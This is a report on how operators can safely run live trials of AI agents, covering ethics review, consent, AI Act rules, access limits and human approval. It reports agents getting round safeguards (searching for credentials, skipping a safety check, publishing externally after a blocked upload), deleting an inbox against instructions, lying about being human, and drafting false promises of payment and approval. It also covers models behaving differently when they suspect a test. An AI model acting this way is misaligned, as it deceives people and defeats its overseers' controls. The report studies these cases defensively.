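With open access, the agent can write to anyone and use any website that doesn't block it. The AI Village and Bottleneck Labs both ran agents this way, with the results described earlier. Only this kind of trial can show whom an agent will approach when it has a goal and almost no restrictions.

The operator of a closed trial can name every participant beforehand. Andon Labs can't name its shop's customers beforehand, but it knows where they will be. With open access, the agent chooses who bears the risk. The people running the AI Village couldn't have asked Rob Pike for permission because they didn't know that an agent would write to him. Few research questions justify open access, and an operator can often answer them more safely by letting the agent write its emails but blocking them from being sent. The operator would learn most of what they wanted to know from the list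 of intended recipients.

### Whether going live is necessary

The main argument for live trials is that simulations leave too much out. Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far" and that it encountered a variety of unexpected situations during Project Vend. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund says Andon Labs wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common.

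A newer argument for live experiments is that some models now suspect they are being tested. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic, on releasing Fable 5.2, said the model voices this suspicion more often than any of its other recent models, which makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to judge. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, offline results will overstate how well it behaves in the real world.

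Critics can reply that most questions about capability can be answered without outsiders. An operator can find out in-house whether an agent can produce an acceptable logo, keep two clients' files apart or draw up a rota. The onion contract doesn't count against this view, because it came from an employee who knew that the shopkeeper was an AI. The episode is a good reason to include real people in a trial, but it doesn't show that they have to be strangers.

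The critics' position is weaker on how strangers behave. Colleagues are unusually patient with an agent, and a participant with $100 of someone else's money has little to lose. A client with a deadline may withhold payment, change the brief halfway through or post an angry review. A closed trial can't show whether such a client would hire the agent at all. The point about suspicion is harder to settle. A closed trial with real goods and money should seem more convincing to an agent than a replay, but an agent could suspect a test even when everything around it is real.

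On balance, the critics are right about most of what operators want to know, and live experiments make sense mainly for questions about strangers. Once a failure has happened live, operators can recreate it in a test. For example, any operator can now put a polite refusal like Heifer International's into a test inbox and see whether a newer agent reports it correctly, without bothering another charity.

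### Conditions for moving up

An operator should give an agent more exposure only when all of the following are true:

1. The operator can write down a question that the current level can't answer.
2. The agent has met a pass mark that the operator set in advance, with the same model, harness and tools that it will have at the next level. If any of these change, the operator repeats the test.
3. The operator has a control for each harm that becomes possible at the next level, and has seen that control work.
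4. The people newly exposed have agreed to take part, or the worst likely harm to them is small and the operator can repair it.

The first condition will probably stop the most trials, because operators often go live out of curiosity or for publicity. Operators can easily neglect the second when a new model comes out mid-trial. The jump from 21.3% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index shows how much a change of model can matter. An agent that becomes better at its work may also become better at things the operator never tested.

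Not every trial has to pass through every level. An agent that will never manage anyone has no reason to practise on employees.

### The levels in the example trial

The operator of the example trial wants to know whether the agent does good enough work, whether it treats clients honestly, and whether clients will hire it.

The operator can answer the first question with offline replay. The list of harms is based on one job in 20 going wrong. If the agent failed 58.7% of the time, like the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, about 35 of the 60 clients would get unacceptable work, for which they would have paid a total of $4,200. The one-in-20 assumption is reasonable only if the operator restricts the agent to kinds of work it does well.

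To check this, the operator replays 60 finished jobs of those kinds. If the agent fails none of them, then by the rule of three its true failure rate is at most 5% (3 in 60), with 95% confidence. If it fails one, the operator needs about 93 jobs in total, with no further failures, to reach the same conclusion. At up to $50 per job, 60 replays cost at most $3,000. Three evaluators who each spend ten minutes on every delivery need 30 hours in total. That is a lot of work for a four-week trial, but skipping it would leave clients to discover the agent's failures.

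For the second question, the operator runs a closed trial. Ten people from outside the team each give the agent two jobs at $120. The operator supplies the $2,400 and gets it back as the agent's earnings. Some of the clients ask the agent whether it is human, and others reject good work or ask what it is doing for its other clients. At eight messages per job, the agent sends 160 messages. If none contains a false claim, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about nine false messages among the 480 in the live trial.

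That limit is too low if the agent repeats a false claim throughout a conversation. The operator then has only 20 independent conversations as evidence, which raises the upper limit to roughly nine deceived clients out of 60. More participants would help, and so would an approval step for the messages most likely to contain a false claim.

Only real clients can answer the third question. They have at least asked for bids, and the platform's hold on payments limits what they can lose. The agent needs access only to the platform's website. Without email or the rest of the web, it also can't publish an attack on a client elsewhere, one of the two harms the operator most wanted to prevent.

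The operator should also ask how many proposals are needed to answer the question. If clients accept 15% of them, as the example assumes, 400 proposals would give an estimate between about 11.5% and 18.5%, and 100 proposals would give one between about 8% and 22%. The wider range is still precise enough to show that some clients will hire an agent, and the agent would send bids to 300 fewer people.

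There is a separate, fairly good reason to send the other 300 proposals, which is to learn about rarer failures. A hundred proposals lead to about 15 jobs, and all 400 lead to about 60. If one job in 20 goes wrong, the operator has a 54% chance of seeing at least one failure in 15 jobs and a 95% chance in 60. The operator can therefore send the first 100 proposals, review what happened, and continue only if learning about the rarer failures is worth the extra exposure.

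## Getting permission from reviewers and the people affected

Before going live, an operator should get permission from reviewers with no stake in the trial and, as far as possible, from the people the agent will deal with. Neither permission replaces the other, because a reviewer can approve a study that its participants would have refused, and a client can agree to a trial without noticing a risk that a reviewer would have caught.

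### What a research ethics board does

A research ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the plan for a study involving people before the study starts. The board often asks for changes, then decides whether to approve the plan. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the knowledge the study could produce. They also check how the researchers will get informed consent (agreement from people who know what the study involves).

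Review boards sometimes let researchers study people without their consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would first check that the risks are no greater than those of daily life, that no other method can answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth it. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community, such as a school, also needs the agreement of whoever is in charge there. Many live trials of agents would fail the second check because a closed trial could answer the same question.

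In the US, the federal rules on human research apply to studies that a federal agency "conducts, supports, or otherwise regulates", in the wording adopted by the Social Security Administration. The rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as quoted by Marshall University. Running a shop with an agent to learn how agents treat employees probably meets this definition, while running it to make money probably doesn't.

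### Who counts as a human subject

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through "intervention or interaction" and uses or analyses it, or if the researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies them. Intervention includes changing someone's environment for research purposes. Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Subject(s)*.

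A client who hires the agent fits this definition fairly well, because the client exchanges messages with the agent and the operator studies them. The agent's messages should count as the operator's own, since otherwise a researcher could avoid review by automating an interview. The operator of the example trial is asking a question about clients, namely whether they will hire an agent, although an operator could argue that the trial collects information only about the agent. The 340 clients who don't hire the agent are probably human subjects too, because the operator analyses their refusals to answer that question.

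Whether a rejected freelancer counts as a human subject depends partly on whether the agent was a competing bidder or the client. A freelancer who loses a job to the agent never communicates with it, and the operator usually records nothing about that person, so the definition of a human subject probably doesn't cover the rival freelancers in the example trial. If the agent is the client, the freelancers it turns down have each sent it a proposal, and they become human subjects if the operator analyses those proposals.

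The recipient of an email is a subject if the operator uses the reply, or the lack of one, to learn something about the recipient. The researchers who answered ColonistOne would be subjects if someone studied their answers for a research project. Heifer International's representatives probably wouldn't be, because they were giving their charity's decision rather than information about themselves. Rob Pike might not be one either, since the AI Village's staff were studying their agents, not him.

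Federal rules on research with human subjects usually don't apply when a company or charity runs a trial without federal money, however many people it involves. In those cases, no board has to review the plan, and no federal research rule requires the operator to ask for consent or tell people afterwards. Consumer law, privacy law and the platform's own terms still apply, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong. This gap existed before AI agents. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes the criticism Facebook faced in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of news feeds to study users' moods. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

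An operator without a review board can ask an outsider to review the plan. The reviewer should gain nothing from the trial, answer Hurst's questions in writing, and have the power to refuse, which the University of Zurich's ethics committee lacked.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts there to post comments written by language models. They wanted to find out whether AI could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments, and the University of Lausanne reports nearly 1,800 in over 1,000 threads.

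The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could appeal to that person. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told this model in its prompt that it need not worry about privacy and that the users had given informed consent, although no user had.

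The researchers told the moderators that they had written none of the comments but had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful". They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

The university's ethics committee received the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the rules. They also changed the plan. The committee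 had approved arguments based on values, but nobody asked it to approve replies tailored to guesses about each user, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

It is still unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started it only after leaving in September 2024, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. But the moderators reported that the university's ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she didn't know whether the university or individuals had carried out the research. An operator can avoid this confusion by naming one responsible person in the plan and asking for a new review if that person leaves.

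The researchers informed the moderators after the study had ended, and the moderators told the forum in late April 2025 and filed a complaint. The university first replied that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The committee now plans a stricter process that includes coordinating with online communities before an experiment. The draft's main finding, that the AI was three to six times more successful at persuasion than humans, remains unpublished, so the benefit meant to justify the deception is in doubt.

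The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on users. That method can't test whether a real person changes their mind in a live discussion, which is what the Zurich team wanted to learn. But the team could have approached the moderators first. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who do so, though the team never found out whether the moderators would have accepted some version of the study.

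### Why reviewing messages doesn't replace consent

Willison objected that no person had reviewed the AI Village's emails. The Zurich researchers say they reviewed every comment, but their study caused far more outrage. Willison acknowledges the review in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* but still calls the comments "unrequested and undisclosed".

Only the person reading a message can decide whether to take part in an experiment, even if a reviewer has judged that the message looks harmless. The reviewer also doesn't know who will read it. A researcher may see no harm in a comment from an invented abuse survivor, but a real survivor might respond by confiding in this invented person. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably kept the study from qualifying as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in their everyday lives.

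The Zurich reviewers also had a conflict of interest, because they needed the comments for their own study. They checked the comments for harm, not truth, so the invented biographies passed. Reviewing comments one at a time also can't reveal damage to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people.

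Users of r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments under rules that banned AI comments. This weakens the defence that they had invited such arguments, much as a client invites bids, and that anyone on an anonymous forum might be lying. Similarly, a client who posts a job on a platform that permits agents has accepted that agents may bid, unlike a client on a platform that bans them.

Approval by a board isn't enough either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University retracted a paper after the community it was about complained, although the team had said it had ethical approval. Hurst herself said she might not have foreseen the invented trauma therapist. The operator should therefore show reviewers examples of the agent's messages from a closed trial, as well as a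 description of what the agent is supposed to write.

### When agents recruit the participants

Between July and September 2025, the AI Village gave its agents the goal of running an experiment on human subjects. The agents, which had no bodies or budget, chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, Claude Opus 4.1 planned for 126 participants, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented rooms and time slots for them.

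The staff worried that the agents would falsely promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, so they sent three messages to prevent this and suggested a design without those promises. GPT-5 wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, but it never showed the survey to anyone. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written summary that may be inaccurate, the staff noticed the promise of confidentiality about a week into the project. The agents could not keep that promise because the AI Village publishes what they do. They removed it and warned participants that their responses would be public.

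The agents recruited 39 people for a survey. They asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to sort participants into groups, but never sorted them, so the survey had no experimental condition. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" when discussing the Reddit study. His point applies here too, because 39 people gave their time to a study that couldn't test what it was meant to test. A reviewer who had asked how the agents would assign the groups would probably have found the error before anyone took part.

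An agent that can invent a charity's endorsement can also invent an ethics board's approval, so a person should write any statement about consent, payment, privacy or approval. The harness should insert the statement without letting the agent change it.

### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for live trials, but they cover only high-risk systems, which are mainly those for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. Articles 60 and 61 allow companies to test these systems on real people before launching them. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists employment, worker management and access to self-employment among the sensitive uses.

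The company first writes a testing plan. The plan must cover the objectives, method, places, people, duration and monitoring of the test, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company then submits the plan to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. The company must also register the test.

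In the 2024 version of Article 60, a test can last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must supervise the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately. If it doesn't, it must suspend the test until it does, or end the test.

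The company must tell participants about the test's nature, objectives and any possible inconvenience, then get their freely given consent before they take part, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.

The definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent's leak of a client's personal data might qualify under the last condition, but its publication of an attack like the one on Shambaugh might not qualify at all. An operator therefore needs a broader definition of its own.

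Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act probably apply to tests in the EU of agents that select job applicants, manage employees or choose among freelancers. They probably don't apply to an agent that only bids for jobs, because it makes no decisions about anyone else's work. Most outreach also falls outside these articles. People who use an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the Act's duties on users. The Act also exempts research before a system's launch, but not real-world testing. A separate exemption covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it would be hard to claim for an agent that is also meant to earn money.

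The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which most of the Act would apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

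Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter from those duties, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect for now, because a company that follows Article 60 can test a system without meeting the full high-risk duties, and nobody has to meet those duties for the listed uses until December 2027. The articles are still a useful model for any operator, particularly their requirements for a written plan, a time limit and a right to withdraw.

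### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the Act affects far more agents, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. A provider can be anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. That may well include an operator who builds a harness around someone else's model. It isn't obvious from a well-written proposal on a freelance platform that an AI wrote it, so the agent should disclose this in the proposal.

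California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. Because the law depends on intent, it might not cover an agent that claims to be human without its operator intending it, as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker. It probably wouldn't cover the thank-you email to Pike either, which wasn't meant to sell anything.

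Neither law requires an operator to disclose that the agent is part of an experiment. A client who knows that an AI wrote the bid may still not know that someone will study the conversation and perhaps publish it. The operator should disclose both the use of AI and the study before the other person has put in much effort. At Andon Market, the disclosure was partial and came only at the interview.

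### Permission in the example trial

The operator of the example trial can ask clients for consent before the agent bids, put a notice with a way to opt out in each proposal, or tell clients afterwards. The table uses assumed reading times of one minute for a separate message and 15 seconds for a notice in a proposal.

| Approach | What the 400 clients receive | Extra reading time | Main weakness |
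|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | A request before any proposal | 6 hours 40 minutes | Clients who agree may not be typical |
| Notice with opt-out | Two or three sentences in the proposal | 1 hour 40 minutes | Some clients won't read it |
| Later debriefing | A message after the trial | 6 hours 40 minutes | Nobody can refuse in advance |

Notice is the best choice for the proposals, because asking for consent first would mean sending 400 strangers an extra message when the proposal is itself only a message. The notice should state that an AI agent wrote the proposal, name the operator, explain that the operator is studying the trial, and give a human contact. Clients who don't want to deal with an agent can ignore the bid and ask the operator to leave them out of the results. The operator needs only a count of the 340 clients who don't hire the agent, not their names.

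The 60 clients who hire the agent take on more risk, so the operator should get their written consent before the clients share any files. The operator should also tell them what the trial found when it ends. This debriefing can't replace consent, because a client who learns a month later that an AI handled confidential files can't undo sharing them.

The main objection to giving notice is that it changes how people behave. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) starts from the finding that people tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. However, its experiment with 1,152 participants suggests that agents that can communicate can overcome this. If notice reduced the hiring rate from 15% to 9%, the agent would win 36 jobs instead of 60, and the operator would have less evidence about rare failures.

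But the operator wants to know whether clients will hire an agent, and a client who believes the bidder is human can't answer that question, so the 9% would be the correct result. A hiring rate that depends on hiding the AI would also be of little use to anyone who must comply with Article 50.

The objection is stronger against telling clients about the study, because they may then be more patient than usual, which would make the agent look better than it is. The operator could test this by giving 200 clients a short notice and 200 a detailed one, both of which mention the AI and the study. With groups of that size, however, the operator couldn't tell a difference of less than about seven percentage points from chance.

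Some studies do require deception. Psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, quoted by Swissinfo, say that researchers sometimes tell participants they are in a study but disguise its exact purpose until the end. An operator could do the same in a closed trial by telling participants that some of the freelancers are agents without saying which. Collins (2026) explains in *The AI behind the curtain* that experimental economists avoid deception partly because participants who suspect it change their behaviour. Hiding the agent therefore doesn't guarantee natural behaviour, especially now that many people expect to encounter AI online.

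The operator can't get consent from everyone the trial might harm. A client can't agree on behalf of the people named in a spreadsheet, so the agent should accept only files from which the client has removed personal details. Getting consent from each rival freelancer isn't realistic either. The closest substitute is permission from the platform, whose role resembles that of the community authority in Hurst's account. The operator should describe the trial to the platform in writing and wait for an answer, even if the platform's published rules already permit agents.

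## Setting limits and requiring approval

Reviewers and clients agree to a particular trial, and the operator then has to keep the agent within it. There are three ways to do that. The operator can use the prompt to tell the agent what it may and may not do. A technical limit, such as a payment card with only $500 on it, makes an action impossible whatever the agent decides. An approval step leaves the decision to a person. These methods fail in different ways, so most trials need all three.

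### What each kind of restraint can bear

An instruction is easy to write and can cover things that no program can reliably check, such as "don't exaggerate your experience". Sometimes it is also necessary. Willison concluded that the AI Village's prompt had to tell its agents not to email strangers, even if their email accounts were disabled, because an agent with an open computer could register for a free account elsewhere. He had first thought that the AI Village should have disabled the accounts instead of telling the agents to stop.

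An instruction to ask for approval works only while the agent has it in its context and follows it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. This worked for weeks in a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that in her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Putting important rules in the fixed part of every prompt makes the agent less likely to lose them, but it can still disregard a rule it has just read.

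A technical limit would have protected Yue better, for example an account that let the agent read and draft emails but not delete them. Such a limit holds even if the agent forgets the rule behind it. However, a program can enforce only what it can check, such as an amount of money, an address or a number of messages, and it can't check whether a proposal is honest.

Agents also look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task, so it searched the computer for other credentials. Another ran a command that failed a safety check, then retried it with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public website after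 an upload to an internal drive failed. Anthropic attributes such behaviour mainly to overeagerness, not hostility. An operator who blocks one route therefore has to check which others the agent's tools leave open.

An approval step lets a person catch a false claim or a tactless message, but it takes time, and its value depends on what makes the agent wait for approval. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) describes a step that works outside the agent, so it doesn't rely on the agent remembering to ask. When the agent tries to connect to a server that isn't on an approved list, the software blocks the connection and prompts the operator for a decision. But an approval stays in force until someone rebuilds the agent's environment, so once the operator allows an email provider, the agent can send later emails through it without further approval.

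Other approval steps depend on the agent asking. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this case mathematically. In each situation, the agent has a proposed action and chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the action goes ahead unchanged, so the person's choice has no effect if the agent acts without asking.

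Overman and Bayati prove that this can still be safe under certain conditions. The main one is that whenever either side changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss equals the change in a single shared function, Φ. Another is that asking is a burden for the agent. Under these conditions, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the person can't be worse off. The designer has to create these incentives by setting the burdens and penalties and training the agent under them. Just writing "ask first" in a prompt does not create them. In the paper's most realistic tests, training reduced safety violations, but a language model played both the person and the agent, so the tests did not measure human attention.

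### How the AI Village changed its rules

Until late December 2025, the AI Village had no rule against writing to strangers. Its staff had given each agent a Google Workspace account to see how well agents ran a merchandise shop or organised an event. The agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists that autumn, but Binksmith told Willison that they hadn't been emailing many people until recently, so the staff hadn't really grappled with the problem.

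The first rule was an instruction not to send unsolicited emails, which the staff added to the agents' prompt and repeated in a message to them. By then, the Christmas emails numbered in the hundreds and had drawn complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Binksmith reported that the agents were "switching their approach completely". They wrote documents about kindness based on consent and began building a platform that people could opt in to. The instruction seems to have worked in the short term, although the agents had also seen the complaints, which may have contributed.

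A ban on all unsolicited email makes it harder for an agent to organise an event, because it needs to invite people. This may be one reason the staff moved to an approval step, which Binksmith described in June 2026. Before an agent contacts real people or posts on a website meant for humans, it has to enter the recipient and the content in a tool called "request outreach approval", and the staff approve or deny the request.

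The staff approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because the agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or didn't consider the question. This is a better test than accuracy alone. The thank-you email to Rob Pike was polite and broadly accurate, but it's hard to see what substantial value it had for him. The staff still have to guess what a stranger will value, and they had also misjudged how people would react to the Christmas emails.

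The agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first, or to write to AIs outside the project.

Much of this system still depends on the agents. An agent has to recognise that it is about to do outreach, then choose to use the tool. In Overman and Bayati's terms, an agent that doesn't ask acts. The agent also has to describe the message accurately and send the version the staff approved. If they refuse, the system prompts the agent not to send the message, but the agent still has its email account and a computer on which it can install any program. Binksmith doesn't say how often the staff refuse requests or how often agents skip the tool, but researchers could look for both in the transcripts the project has released.

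The exemptions also leave gaps. A reply to someone who wrote first is less intrusive, but it can still be false or reveal a secret. GPT-4 lied when the TaskRabbit worker asked it a question, and Gaskell gave its logs to a reporter who asked for them. The exemption for AIs works only if no person reads the other agent's inbox and the agent can tell an AI's address from a human's.

An operator could close most of these gaps by having the harness hold every outgoing message until a person approves it. That would be difficult in the AI Village, where the agents can use almost any website and the aim is to see what they do with that freedom. It is much easier for an agent that works on only one platform.

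### Limits to set before the trial

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its companion report on managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) begins with "least privilege", the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs for its current task. For a live experiment, this means going through the following limits in order.

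The operator first names one person responsible for the agent, and a deputy for when that person is away. Both need the authority to pause the agent without asking anyone. Their names and contact details should appear wherever the agent introduces itself.

The agent then gets accounts of its own. If it uses the operator's accounts, nobody can easily tell afterwards who sent what, and the agent can reach everything the operator can. Bengio and colleagues recommend credentials that cover only specific actions, expire after a set time and don't work if the agent passes them on. The operator's passwords shouldn't be on the agent's computer, since an agent that is stuck may go looking for them. Even a single account can give an agent access to many other services. The AI Village's agents could use their Google accounts to sign in to other websites, and some joined Substack, Twitter and a service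 for selling printed goods.

A spending cap works best when the bank or card company enforces it. For one event in San Francisco, the AI Village gave a human organiser, Larissa Schiavo, a $1,000 budget that she could spend when the agents asked. She could also object to their proposals or suggest alternatives, according to AI Digest, so the agents couldn't skip the cap or the approval step. A card limit alone doesn't stop an agent from running up debts, because a caterer, for example, may agree to be paid later. The agent's scope should therefore forbid it to order on credit or sign contracts.

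A harness can restrict whom the agent writes to by checking each recipient against a contact list and discarding any message to someone who isn't on it. In a closed trial, the list can contain every participant. On a freelance platform, it can contain clients who have an open job or have hired the agent. The harness should compile the list from the platform's records, because an agent that maintains its own contact list can add anyone.

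Limiting how many messages an agent can send reduces how far a mistake can spread before someone notices. A daily limit isn't enough. ColonistOne was allowed 50 emails a day, or about 4,500 over three months, so the 2,150 it sent were well within the rule. The operator also needs a limit for the whole trial and one for each recipient, so that the agent can't send someone ten messages in a day about a job they haven't accepted.

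An agent's access to a client's data should end when the job ends. The simplest arrangement is a separate workspace and memory for each client, which the harness deletes after the client has accepted the work and any period for disputes has passed. An agent with one shared memory could carry details from one client's files into another client's job, even if the files are separate. Bengio and colleagues describe a Tencent Cloud service that runs each session on its own virtual machine and clears the memory at the end. They also cite Anthropic's view that an agent's environment needs restrictions on both files and network connections, since an agent that gets past one restriction can use that access to get around the other.

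Finally, the agent should contact people only while someone is available to supervise it. The AI Village runs for four hours each weekday. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, was active for 59 hours without a break around the time it attacked Scott Shambaugh. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, told Goldman that he wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept. The agent can still prepare drafts overnight. The harness should treat an unanswered request for approval as a refusal.

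### Deciding which actions need approval

A person can't approve everything a busy agent does. Bengio and colleagues define human oversight as structured human decisions at points set according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

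Some companies already divide actions in a similar way. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks altogether. The people running a trial should likewise block any action that could do serious harm and that the trial doesn't need, rather than rely on a tired person to refuse it every time.

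The table applies the three criteria to an agent that works as a freelancer.

| Action | Main risk | Can anyone undo it? | Does it involve private information? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for jobs | Wasted time for the operator | Yes | No | The agent |
| Sending a proposal | A false claim | Yes, until the client hires | Rarely | A person at first, who later checks a sample |
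| Answering a routine question | A careless promise | Usually, with a correction | Sometimes | A person at first, who later checks a selection |
| Answering a complaint | An insult or a dispute | Hardly | Often | A person |
| Delivering work | Faulty work | The cost, but not the delay | Often | A person |
| Sending a client's files to anyone else | A leak | No | Yes | Nobody, because the harness blocks it |

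The harness has to decide which actions need approval, for example by holding every message with an attachment until a person approves it. If the agent decides which messages are routine, the operator still has to rely on the agent to ask for approval. Simple rules will miss some cases, such as an insult with no obvious keywords, and an automated monitor can catch some of those.

An approval step should let a person edit an agent's action as well as approve or reject it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers all three options. Editing is quicker than sending a draft back, but the operator should record every edit as an error so that a heavily corrected agent doesn't appear to have a perfect record.

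That record matters because Bengio and colleagues recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This is sensible, but a good record may not last. The AI Village's emails about the puzzle game became dishonest after the first few. Random checks should therefore continue until the trial ends, and the operator should require full approval again whenever they change the model or its tools.

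The consensus has more than 100 contributors, but it isn't experimental evidence that the method works. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report's findings exploratory. They also note that companies' own evidence shows strain when people have to approve each action.

### What repeated approval does to people

An approval step is useful only if the reviewer pays attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies currently build and use agents makes reviewers less likely to pay attention over time.

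Some argue that human oversight of agents weakens for two reasons. First, an agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can examine them, so people start to rely on shortcuts. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Second, people who supervise an agent no longer do the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill needed to spot its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about automation in 1983, noting that operators get less practice at handling failures as a system becomes more reliable.

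Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of their other evidence is less relevant here. For example, they cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but approving emails is a very different task.

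Anthropic has tested more directly whether people pay attention to approval requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

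These results need some caution. Anthropic was testing an automated check that it wanted to make the default, and the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator whose agent is writing to clients. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command. If it didn't, differences between testers could explain part of the drop. But even the early figure of 17% is very low, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on human approval.

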